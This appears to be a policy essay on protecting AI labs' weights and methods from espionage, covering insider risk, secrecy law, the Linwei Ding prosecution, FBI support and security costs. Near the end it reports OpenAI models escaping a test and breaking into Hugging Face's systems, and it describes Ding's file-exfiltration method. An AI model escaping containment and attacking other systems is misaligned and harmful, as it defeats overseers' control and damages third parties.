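The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and known cases suggest a lower one. Researchers at the US Defense Department counted 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015, about three a year. With a few million people cleared at any time, that is very roughly one in a million a year. At that rate, the yearly risk from even 3,000 people would be only 0.3 per cent. But the count leaves out spies who were never caught, and most people with clearances know nothing that a foreign service would pay much for. The rate must be higher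 among the few who do, and a lab's 50 would be among them.

The formula also assumes that one person's betrayal doesn't make anyone else's more or less likely. But betrayals can cluster. John Walker brought a friend, his brother and his son into his spy ring, and a bitter dispute inside a company could turn several employees against it at once. If the average risk per person stays the same, clustering lowers the chance of at least one betrayal in a given year but raises the chance of two in the same year.

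Clustering therefore matters most for the rule that two people must approve access to weights. If people turn independently, the chance that two or more do so in the same year is about 3.7 per cent among 3,000 people and about 1 in 80,000 among 50. The second figure is unreliable because a spy who needs an accomplice will look for one.

A foreign intelligence service can also undo much of the benefit of a small group by concentrating on its members. Suppose that, on top of the ordinary risk, a state approaches ten people with access each year, and each approach has a 1 per cent chance of working. The ten approaches alone give it about a 10 per cent chance of success, whether it chooses from 3,000 people or 50. The total yearly risk is then 33 per cent for the large group and 10 per cent for the small one. Cutting access from 3,000 people to 50 therefore removes more than two-thirds of the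 risk, compared with 98 per cent if the state made no approaches.

The state first has to find out who the 50 are, and a lab can make that harder by not advertising their jobs. The lab can also afford to look after 50 people, for instance by paying for their home security and giving them someone to call when a stranger offers a consulting job. Doing this for 3,000 people, some of whom work for other companies, would be much harder.

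All this mainly helps protect weights. Hundreds of researchers may need to know how a lab trains its models, so the lab can't cut that group to 50 without stopping much of the work. The calculation also leaves out people who were never supposed to have access, such as Alfozan, who wasn't allowed in the conference room, according to prosecutors.

### Should labs hire only citizens?

A state can pressure people abroad through relatives it can reach, for example by threatening a parent's job or refusing to let a brother travel. China's intelligence law also requires its citizens to support the state's intelligence work. An employee under this pressure might give in despite being loyal to the lab. Lab staff are probably less tempted by money than agency spies were. Moscow paid Ames about $2.5 million over nine years, while the researcher whom xAI sued had sold about $7 million of company shares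 just before he left.

Saudi Arabia has recruited employees of a technology company before. In 2015 Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer at Twitter, looked up the private details of thousands of accounts, including some belonging to critics of the Saudi government. He flew to Saudi Arabia the day after his managers confronted him, and American prosecutors later charged him with acting as a Saudi agent. In 2022 a jury convicted a former colleague, Ahmad Abouammo, of the same offence. Abouammo was a US citizen, so a rule against hiring non-citizens would have kept out Alzabarah but not him.

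Intelligence agencies employ only citizens, and Ames, Hanssen, Montes and Walker were all American citizens with clearances. Their cases can't show that foreigners are no more dangerous than anyone else, though people often cite them for this, because an agency that employs only citizens will find only citizens among its traitors. They do show that citizenship and a clearance are not enough to prevent spying. Defense Department researchers found that about two-thirds of American spies since 1990 had volunteered, so nobody had to threaten their families. They also found that spies in this period were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens or to have ties abroad, which is some evidence that foreign ties increase the risk.

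Two Los Alamos physicists, Klaus Fuchs from Germany and Theodore Hall from New York, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. Excluding foreign-born scientists would have kept out Fuchs but not Hall. The laboratory would also have lost Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, and it might not have finished the bomb by 1945.

A lab that turned away foreign researchers would face the same loss, and some of the people it rejected would go to work for its rivals. The United States made this mistake with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 officials revoked his clearance because they suspected him of being a communist. They kept him in the country for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme.

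Cutting the number of people with access lowers the risk more than excluding foreigners does, even on pessimistic assumptions about foreigners. Suppose that 3,000 people have access and 40 per cent of them are foreign citizens. Suppose also that each foreigner has a 3 in 10,000 chance of betraying the lab in a given year, and everyone else a 1 in 10,000 chance. The yearly chance of at least one betrayal is then about 42 per cent. Removing all 1,200 foreigners would reduce it to 16 per cent. Cutting the group to 50 with the same mix of nationalities would reduce it to below 1 per cent.

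A lab might still want stricter rules for those 50 people, and it would lose little talent by having them, because most of its researchers don't need to handle the weights directly. It would do better to ask about close relatives whom a hostile state could reach than about citizenship, since a naturalised citizen may have a mother in Beijing while a foreign colleague may have no family there. American law also generally forbids employers to turn down many permanent residents and refugees for not being citizens, unless a law or government contract requires it. Stricter rules for a small group wouldn't protect training methods, because a lab that wants the best researchers in the world will have to share those methods with people whose families live under governments that want them.

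## Can labs make up for lacking secrecy laws and a counterintelligence service?

Labs can make up for part of what they lack. They can hire people who have spent careers catching spies, and they can call the FBI. But no statute makes their research secret, and they can't tap a suspect's phone or recruit a source inside a foreign intelligence service. How much these limits hurt them depends on whether an agency's legal powers prevent losses or mostly punish people afterwards.

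### What American law gives an agency

Classification can be enforced only if a law punishes people who ignore it. In the United States that law is mainly the Espionage Act of 1917. Someone who passes national defence information to a person with no right to it faces up to ten years in prison on each count. Someone who passes it to a foreign government can get life or, in some cases, death. Prosecutors don't have to prove that someone who leaked to a newspaper or a chat group meant to help another country.

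CIA officers also agree to submit anything they write about intelligence for review before publication, for the rest of their lives. In 1977 Frank Snepp, a former officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government sued, though it accepted for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still ruled in 1980 that Snepp had to hand over his earnings from the book.

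Agencies are almost as free to choose whom they employ. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the board hearing federal workers' appeals can't review the merits of a refusal. In another case that year, the Court let the CIA's director dismiss staff whenever he thought it advisable, subject only to constitutional claims.

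### What a lab has instead

| Purpose | US intelligence agency | AI lab in California |
|---|---|---|
| Punish disclosure | Espionage Act: up to 10 years a count, or life for helping a foreign state | Economic Espionage Act: up to 10 years a count, or 15 for helping a foreign state |
| Control what former staff reveal | Review before publication, for life | Confidentiality agreements, which the lab enforces by suing |
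| Keep former staff from rivals | Legal limits on working for foreign governments | None, because non-compete clauses are void |
| Turn away risky applicants | Courts rarely intervene | Not on grounds of national origin or, for many people, citizenship |
| Watch a suspect outside work | The FBI can, with a court's permission | Only on company accounts, devices and premises |

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing a trade secret a federal crime, and since 2016 companies have been able to sue for damages in federal court. To count as a trade secret, information must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it. Careless security therefore weakens a lab's case in court as well as making theft easier.

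Trade-secret law also allows competitors to use a method they discovered themselves or worked out by studying a product. Once a secret becomes generally known, the lab can pursue the thief but can't stop everyone else from using it. A leaked intelligence report, by contrast, stays classified even after newspapers print it, though that doesn't help much if adversaries have read it.

California has refused to enforce non-compete clauses since 1872. A researcher there can leave one lab on Friday and start at its closest rival on Monday, provided they take no documents and don't use the old lab's secrets. The old lab can't easily check whether they use secrets they remember. Rules differ elsewhere, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some British staff to non-competes of up to a year.

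Discrimination law bars labs from screening out applicants because they or their parents were born in China. Federal law makes an exception for jobs that require a clearance under a statute or presidential order, but a lab can't claim the exception to protect its own trade secrets. Unlike most government departments, though, American labs can usually dismiss people without giving a reason.

Confidentiality agreements have limits too. Under the 2016 law, employees can't be prosecuted or sued for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer if they do so to report a suspected crime. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, protects some staff who report catastrophic risks from AI. Agencies also have whistleblowers, but the official channels lead to inspectors and congressional committees that can hold classified information.

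SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, including how they secure unreleased weights. In a set of proposals to governments in June, Anthropic (2026) asked Congress to go further. Developers would publish a risk report every six months, show outside evaluators the full text, and tell the government within 15 days if someone stole a covered model's weights. Both SB 53 and Anthropic's proposals let companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, so a thief would learn little from the public versions. The unredacted reports are a bigger risk, because each evaluator who holds one is another target. Anthropic would require evaluators to have security that matches the sensitivity of what they can access.

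### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers to a personal cloud account. According to the indictment, he avoided detection at the time by pasting the contents of company files into the Notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading the PDFs.

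When Ding began copying, a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him as its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in Shanghai. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

The indictment says Google noticed further uploads in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. At the end of that month, Google learned that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing. It searched its logs of his network activity only after that, and found the earlier uploads, which went back 19 months.

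The FBI arrested Ding in March 2024. At his trial in January 2026, his lawyers argued that the documents didn't meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that he had never used, shared or tried to sell them, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

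In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Those counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had pointed to his application to a talent programme run by the Shanghai authorities, in which he wrote about helping China gain world-class computing power. But MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues were affiliated with the government or that he meant to give it the secrets. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

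The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervision and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the size of the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives $25,000. Ding is appealing.

He was sentenced more than four years after he began copying. Open models catch up so quickly that a stolen model could go out of date in about a twelfth of that time. Chip designs and data-centre software stay current somewhat longer.

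In October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Ding's company, on the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and on three related partnerships. China Money Network reports that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. Sanctions can make stolen technology less profitable for a company that wants American money, but they don't hinder an intelligence service.

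Such a service could also exploit the gap left by the acquittal. If it works through a private start-up and hides its role from the engineer, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the engineer knew a government would benefit, and would then have to settle for the lesser charge.

### Does the threat of prison prevent theft?

People often cite the Ding case to show that the law reaches thieves too late. The agencies' cases are no better.

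| Who | Employer | From first known theft to arrest | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Hanssen | FBI | 21 years | Life |
| Ana Montes | Defense Intelligence Agency | 16 years | 25 years |
| Aldrich Ames | CIA | Nearly 9 years | Life |
| Linwei Ding | Google | 22 months | A day less than a year |
| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard | More than a year | 15 years |
| Chenguang Gong | A private research company | About 10 months | 46 months |
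| Reality Winner | A National Security Agency contractor | 25 days | 5 years 3 months |

These cases aren't a fair sample, because they are only the ones that became public. But they suggest that the speed of an arrest depends much more on how soon somebody notices the theft than on which law the thief broke. Winner printed a secret report in May 2017 and mailed it to a news website. When the website asked the government about it, the agency found from its logs that only six people had printed the report, and that one of them had emailed the website from a work computer. A lab can keep logs like those without special powers.

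The sentences do differ. Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files on missile-detection technology, pleaded guilty to only one count of trade-secret theft, according to the Department of Justice, but his sentence was almost four times as long as Ding's. Espionage Act sentences are even longer. An engineer who thinks there is a one in five chance of being caught would face an expected punishment of about ten weeks in prison based on Ding's sentence, compared with three years based on Teixeira's.

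It is harder to say whether that difference prevents thefts, since nobody can count the people it deterred. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence officer, knew that Ames had gone to prison for life in 1994, but he resumed spying in 1999. Prison sentences also don't deter foreign hackers who never leave their own country. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial.

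Heavy penalties also help investigators learn what a spy gave away. Hanssen pleaded guilty to avoid execution, and his deal required him to tell investigators what he had disclosed. Ames and Montes also made deals that required them to talk. An agency can then warn the sources who are still alive and abandon the methods the enemy knows about. Prosecutors have less to bargain with when a lab's engineer faces a year in prison, but there is also less damage the lab could repair, because it can't take back a stolen method.

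The powers that prevent losses work before anyone commits a crime. An agency can refuse a clearance on a suspicion too weak to hold up in court, or move an officer off sensitive work while investigators check his bank records. It can also use prepublication review to remove secrets from what its officers write. Labs lack some of these powers, which probably weakens their security more than the shorter prison sentences do.

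### What only a counterintelligence service may do

A lab may monitor its own network, laptops and buildings, but it would commit a crime by tapping an employee's home phone or breaking into a server that a foreign hacker was using. The FBI can do both with the right court order. In 1978 Congress set up a special court, which meets in secret and can let the FBI monitor someone it has good reason to think is working for a foreign power. The FBI can also use messages that the National Security Agency intercepts abroad.

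Britain caught Klaus Fuchs through intercepted Soviet telegrams. American codebreakers worked for years on telegrams sent during the war, and in 1949 the decrypts pointed to him. Nothing at Los Alamos had exposed him. By then, the Soviet Union had had his description of the bomb for four years.

The most valuable warnings come from inside the rival service. In 2000 the FBI paid a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million for the file on a spy whose name the Russians didn't know. The file contained a recording of the spy's voice and a plastic bag with his fingerprints, which identified him as Robert Hanssen. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, began giving French intelligence thousands of documents about the Soviet programme to steal Western technology. The documents listed what the KGB wanted and which officers were collecting it. According to Gus Weiss, a White House official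 who worked on the plan, the CIA used the list to pass faulty parts and designs to the Soviet Union. Many of the officers were soon sent home.

Companies were the victims of that programme, and none of them could have obtained Vetrov's documents. A lab knows only about the attacks on itself that it detects. An intelligence service with a source in Beijing or Moscow might learn that a lab is a target before the operation starts, and perhaps which engineer the spies plan to approach.

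Intelligence services also run double agents, who appear to work for one side while reporting to the other. A company can take part in such an operation if the FBI runs it. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk in Nanjing. After the FBI found out, the engineer agreed to stay in contact with Xu and send him documents that GE had made safe to share. Xu asked to meet in Belgium, where police arrested him in April 2018. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison, and the United States returned him to China in a 2024 prisoner exchange.

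A lab can do some modest counterintelligence on its own. It can plant a convincing but useless training recipe in a restricted folder and see who opens it, or give each team a slightly different copy of a plan and wait for one to turn up elsewhere. These tricks are legal and inexpensive, and they work against hackers as well as insiders. But they don't identify the people behind the theft, which is usually the first step in a counterintelligence investigation.

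### Hiring former spies and calling the FBI

Labs have been bringing in people with the experience they lack. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice the CIA's deputy director.

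These people know how a foreign service picks a target, how a recruited employee behaves, and whom to call in Washington, so hiring them narrows the gap in skill between labs and intelligence agencies. But it doesn't give the labs an agency's powers. Mahairas can no longer ask a judge for a wiretap, and Cohen can't look up a job applicant in the CIA's files. An advisory council that meets a few times a year is even less involved in day-to-day security.

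A lab depends on the FBI for powers it lacks itself. In October, the bureau's director, Kash Patel, called protecting American AI "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities" when he announced the arrest over the recorder at OpenAI, according to the US Department of Justice. OpenAI's own staff had found the recorder, and the public record doesn't show whether the FBI had any warning. Outsiders also can't tell how many plots the FBI has quietly stopped at labs, since neither the FBI nor the labs would have a reason to publish them.

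The Cipher Brief proposed in 2025 that the government make this help routine. Intelligence agencies would look for foreign operations against AI developers and warn the companies through classified and unclassified channels, as they already do for power companies and other critical infrastructure. One department would be responsible for the industry's security, but the labs would keep control of their own systems.

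Intelligence agencies may delay or blur a warning to protect its source, which companies can find frustrating. Suppose the CIA learns from a source in Beijing that a particular engineer has agreed to steal a model. If the lab sacks the engineer the next morning, the Chinese service will wonder who talked. The CIA may therefore prefer to wait, or to send a warning so vague that the lab can't act on it. An agency protecting its own secrets can face the same conflict, but the people who protect the source and the people who protect the secret answer to the same director.

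### What the Super Intelligence Force does

When the Justice Department announced the OpenAI arrest, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the case showed why the President's new Super Intelligence Force was so important. "Super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. The Force is a committee that coordinates federal policy, although its name and Clayton's post suggest an organisation that hunts spies.

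Trump announced the White House AI task force on 4 October 2026, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chair. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Daws' *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026), their job includes carrying out a voluntary accord that six AI developers had signed with the White House, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

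The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force has commissioned a study of AI's risks from the President's science advisers. Michael is to build a system through which labs give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. The Force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, and Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, says it is concentrating on getting companies to behave responsibly under existing law.

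The reporting system could help. If three labs each report one odd job applicant, an analyst with access to government files may spot that the same intelligence service sent all three. But the labs most need to receive information from the government, and under this system they would mainly supply it. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, so he could arrange for them to share more with the labs, but so far nobody has announced that he has. In November the Justice Department launched a separate Super Intelligence Task Force, meant to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*).

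An executive order that Trump signed in June goes a little further on access by creating a framework in which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes that the framework is voluntary but could become a foundation for stronger oversight.

### Could a lab borrow the state's secrecy powers?

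The current presidential order prevents officials from simply declaring the labs' secrets classified. They can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced, which excludes a model that a lab trains with its own money for its own customers.

Defence contractors make up for these gaps by working for the government. Thousands of American companies hold facility clearances, which let them keep classified material on their premises. A company can't apply on its own; a government agency or another cleared contractor has to sponsor it because a job requires access to classified information. The government then investigates the staff who will handle the material, inspects the buildings, and checks whether foreign owners could influence the company. The company also has to report suspicious approaches.

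Labs that do classified work have some cleared employees. But the rules for classified work protect the government's information, and they don't cover a lab's commercial models unless a contract says so. Contractors have also lost many secrets. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents, worked for a contractor. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 to helping military hackers steal plans for Boeing's C-17 transport plane and other aircraft over several years.

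The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office order private inventors to keep an invention secret if an agency thinks a patent application would endanger national security, even if the government paid for none of the research. Several thousand of these orders are in force. But the Act does little for labs because it applies to inventions that someone wants to patent. A patent has to describe the invention to the public, so a lab that wants to hide a training method doesn't apply for one.

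Congress went much further with nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing them is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, regardless of who they are or who funded the work, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". It doesn't have to be marked as secret, and a private physicist who works out a bomb design at home cannot legally publish it.

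The government tested this power in 1979, when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication for six months. Then a newspaper printed a letter with much the same information, the government dropped the case, and the article came out. No higher court decided whether the Act's restriction on private speech was constitutional.

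It would be hard to define what a similar law for AI should cover. The government had run almost all American bomb research from the start, so in 1946 there was little outside work to suppress. Thousands of universities and companies do AI research, much of it on the same methods the labs use. A definition broad enough to cover a lab's best training recipe could make a student's paper illegal, while a narrow one would miss the next important idea. Weights are easier to define, since Congress could cover those of models above a certain level of ability. The law would still have to let companies sell access to these models, much as nuclear power stations sell electricity without publishing reactor secrets.

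### The case for state protection

In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known argument that only the state can adequately protect AI labs' secrets. He thinks private companies could probably withstand ordinary economic espionage if they tried. But he argues that they couldn't withstand a top-priority state operation, because they lack the authority to vet people intensively or threaten leakers with prison, and they lack the National Security Agency's expertise. He wants researchers to work in rooms that meet government security standards, take regular integrity tests, and have less freedom to leave their jobs.

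His main evidence is an unnamed security expert's estimate. The expert thought China would probably get the weights if that were its highest priority, even after an all-out private effort to protect them, and that only something like a government project could bring its chances below 10 per cent. This is one person's judgement about the most extreme attacker.

Aschenbrenner also offers a counterexample, writing that quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But the comparison has limits. Trading firms in New York can pay people who resign to stay out of the industry for a year or more, which a Californian lab can't require, and by then many of the firms' secrets are out of date. The firms also worry mostly about rivals rather than intelligence services. And they still lose secrets. In 2024 Jane Street sued a competitor, Millennium,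 accusing two former Jane Street traders of taking a very profitable strategy there.

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) makes a more graduated proposal that would leave low-risk models alone. For the riskiest, Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of government secrecy, wants government-audited data centres, cleared staff, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. He points out that prosecutions like Ding's catch spies only after they have got in. The record of arrests supports this, though the same is true of spies in the FBI and CIA.

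According to Arnold, opponents of heavy regulation reply that labs already have good reason to protect themselves and that the United States will stay ahead by innovating faster. Heavy regulation could slow labs considerably. If a lab hires 30 people a week and each needs a clearance that takes six months, about 780 recruits are waiting at any time. Many of the best recruits could never get a clearance because they aren't citizens.

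Aschenbrenner answers that keeping a lead while moving at 90 per cent of full speed is better than racing ahead and having everything stolen. A 10 per cent slowdown loses a lab a little over a month's progress each year. When he wrote, he expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, so a month would matter little. Today open models, many of them Chinese, trail by about four months, and the same slowdown would use up more than a quarter of that lead in a year. Whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on why the lead is so short, which the public evidence doesn't settle. If theft and distillation are the main reasons, better security could save at least as much of the lead as it uses up. If Chinese developers are catching up mostly through their own work, better security would slow American labs without slowing them.

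Secrecy also keeps out people who might find mistakes. In 1978 the patent office put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. It withdrew the order within months, after he and his university protested. Open research went on to produce the encryption methods that banks and websites now depend on, partly because strangers kept trying to break them. Outside researchers similarly test AI labs' claims about safety, and most of them would have no clearance. Governments could clear a few evaluators, but many more people might notice a flaw.

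A government that decides who may work on the strongest models can also remove people it dislikes. Officials revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954, after he argued against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a small group with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to seize power. Secrecy would make such a plan harder for legislators or courts to discover. Leaving the models with a few companies also concentrates power, but those companies compete with one another and are subject to the law.

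State protection can also fail. In 2014 and 2015, Chinese hackers stole about 22 million people's records from the US Office of Personnel Management, including security clearance application forms. Putting every lab employee through the same clearance process would create a file on each of them that a foreign intelligence service could steal.

The government could avoid most of these drawbacks by giving clearances only to the fifty or so people at a lab who can access the model weights. It already clears some private staff at power companies and banks so that it can brief them on threats. The FBI could then investigate the cleared lab staff and tell them what it knows. The models would stay in private hands, and researchers could go on publishing. Training methods would be no safer, because too many people need to know them.

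## Does commercial competition leave labs less secure than agencies?

Commercial competition probably does leave labs less secure than agencies, at least against foreign intelligence services. It gives a lab a strong reason to stop thieves who would take its customers, but a much weaker reason to stop a spy service that would use a stolen model quietly. Agencies don't compete for customers, though they too have often put other work ahead of security.

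### Who pays for a theft

A lab that tightens its security bears the whole burden in money, engineers' time and slower research. If someone steals its model, the lab suffers only part of the harm. Other people suffer the rest, such as patients at a hospital that an attacker hacks using the model. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and they expect companies to spend too little to prevent it.

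Suppose a theft would cost the lab $10 billion and everyone else $40 billion. A security measure that costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points saves the lab an average of $500 million a year, so the lab will pay for it. A second measure costs $1.5 billion a year and cuts the chance by six points. The lab will refuse this one because it would save the lab only $600 million a year, even though it would save the lab and everyone else a combined $3 billion a year.

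*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a more extreme example. If a foreign state plants a hidden fault in a model to exploit in a future war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. The proposal adds that a lab puts itself at a disadvantage if it invests heavily in security and its rivals don't.

A lab that tightens its security alone also protects the public less than one might expect from its spending. Suppose three labs have equally good models, and a state has an independent 20 per cent chance of stealing each one. Its chance of getting at least one model is about 49 per cent. If one lab cuts its own risk to 2 per cent, the state's chance falls only to 37 per cent. If all three do, it falls to 6 per cent.

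The argument is weaker when the thief is a competitor. Anthropic's November filing to investors reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, if a rival used stolen weights to take a tenth of its customers for four months, Anthropic would lose about $2.3 billion in revenue. But if an intelligence service used the same weights to break into foreign ministries, Anthropic might lose no sales and might never find out. Profit therefore gives labs more reason to guard against distillers and commercial spies than against the best-equipped states.

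Customers and insurers put some pressure on labs to improve security, but little of it concerns model weights. Business customers ask for proof of security mainly to protect their own data. Cyber insurance typically covers lawsuits, repairs and lost business, but not the value of a stolen trade secret. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has told its insurers to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks.

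Shareholders may care more about breaches. American rules require a listed company to disclose a breach within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. This gives managers a reason to prevent breaches, but it may also discourage them from looking hard for them.

Governments have stepped in when other industries spent too little on security. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The regimes' creators believed that market forces alone wouldn't produce adequate protection. For AI, the researchers think binding federal standards would protect best against state attackers but cost the industry most. A scheme tied to government purchasing would cost less, but labs could avoid it by not selling to the government.

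### The warnings at OpenAI

The Reuters story that AsiaOne carried in November 2026 suggests how these incentives work inside a company. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that employees had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The employees told senior executives and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

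Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, made a similar accusation against AI leaders in general. He wrote on X that they "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to keep out America's greatest adversaries. OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann replied that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job".

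Those actions were substantial. According to one of Reuters' sources, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI said a quarter of its product engineers had joined its last security sprint, a period of concentrated work on finding and fixing weaknesses. The two accounts probably describe the same move. If so, the evidence for it doesn't rest on one anonymous source.

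The five people's account has limits. Security staff in most companies think their managers spend too little on security, and those who felt ignored are more likely to talk to reporters. But some of the evidence is written. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two employees told top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time.

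Months later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As far as is publicly known, nobody stole any weights, but a thief can also exploit a test environment that nobody watches closely. According to EconoTimes, the five people said OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its test environments, and OpenAI said its internal tools now get regular reviews.

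The timing of the reassignment counts against OpenAI. It did not move a quarter of its engineers until August, weeks after disclosing that its models had attacked another company. It could have moved some of them earlier, when its own staff were asking for more security.

Anthropic acted sooner, by its own account. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in early April its security team decided the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

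The results included fewer accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and computing clusters that block all outgoing traffic by default. Both are well-known precautions, yet Anthropic was still putting them in place in 2026, when it was already one of the world's most valuable targets.

### What top-level protection would cost

Paying security engineers is cheap for a company of Anthropic's size. If each of the 150 engineers cost $1 million a year and spent three months on the work, the total was about $38 million, or 0.2 per cent of a quarter's revenue. The features they would otherwise have built may have been worth far more.

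SL5, the level meant to stop most top-priority state operations, would cost much more. The IFP proposal sets out a national programme lasting two or three years, which the White House would coordinate. The government would:

1. study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, and whether existing sites could be converted;
2. build small prototypes that can run models but not train them;
3. build full-scale centres with the labs, chipmakers and cloud companies.

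The government would own the centres, and companies would help run them. IFP says construction would cost "tens of billions" of dollars but doesn't break the figure down, so it is only a rough guide. The programme would also include research on safer chips and software, and government hackers would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them. IFP wants the tools to be ready before the country needs them, without making labs use them all at once.

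Tens of billions of dollars is a lot for one lab but a small share of what the industry spends. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that American companies plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres. If they spend $300 billion a year, a $30 billion programme spread over three years would add about 3 per cent to their spending. IAPS also argues that security is cheaper, and sometimes only possible, when builders include it from the start. Every large data centre that opens without it therefore makes SL5 more expensive to reach.

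Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and now runs the non-profit Palisade Research, gave a much higher estimate in a February 2024 talk. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but warned that this figure wasn't well calibrated. He also cited RAND's view that the research might take five years.

His guess now looks high for a company of Anthropic's size. Its operating costs are about $70 billion a year, slightly more than its revenue, and a third of those costs would be $23 billion. The US government estimated that it spent about $18 billion in 2017 on classifying and protecting information, with millions of people cleared to see it. A lab with a few thousand employees shouldn't need more than that. Most of the lab's budget goes to computing, and the cost of vetting staff or redesigning a chip doesn't double when the lab buys twice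 as many chips.

Some security costs, however, grow with the amount of computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring costs roughly 20 per cent as much as the computing it monitors. The system looks for misbehaving models and also for data theft. OpenAI says that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays". It paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and in August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

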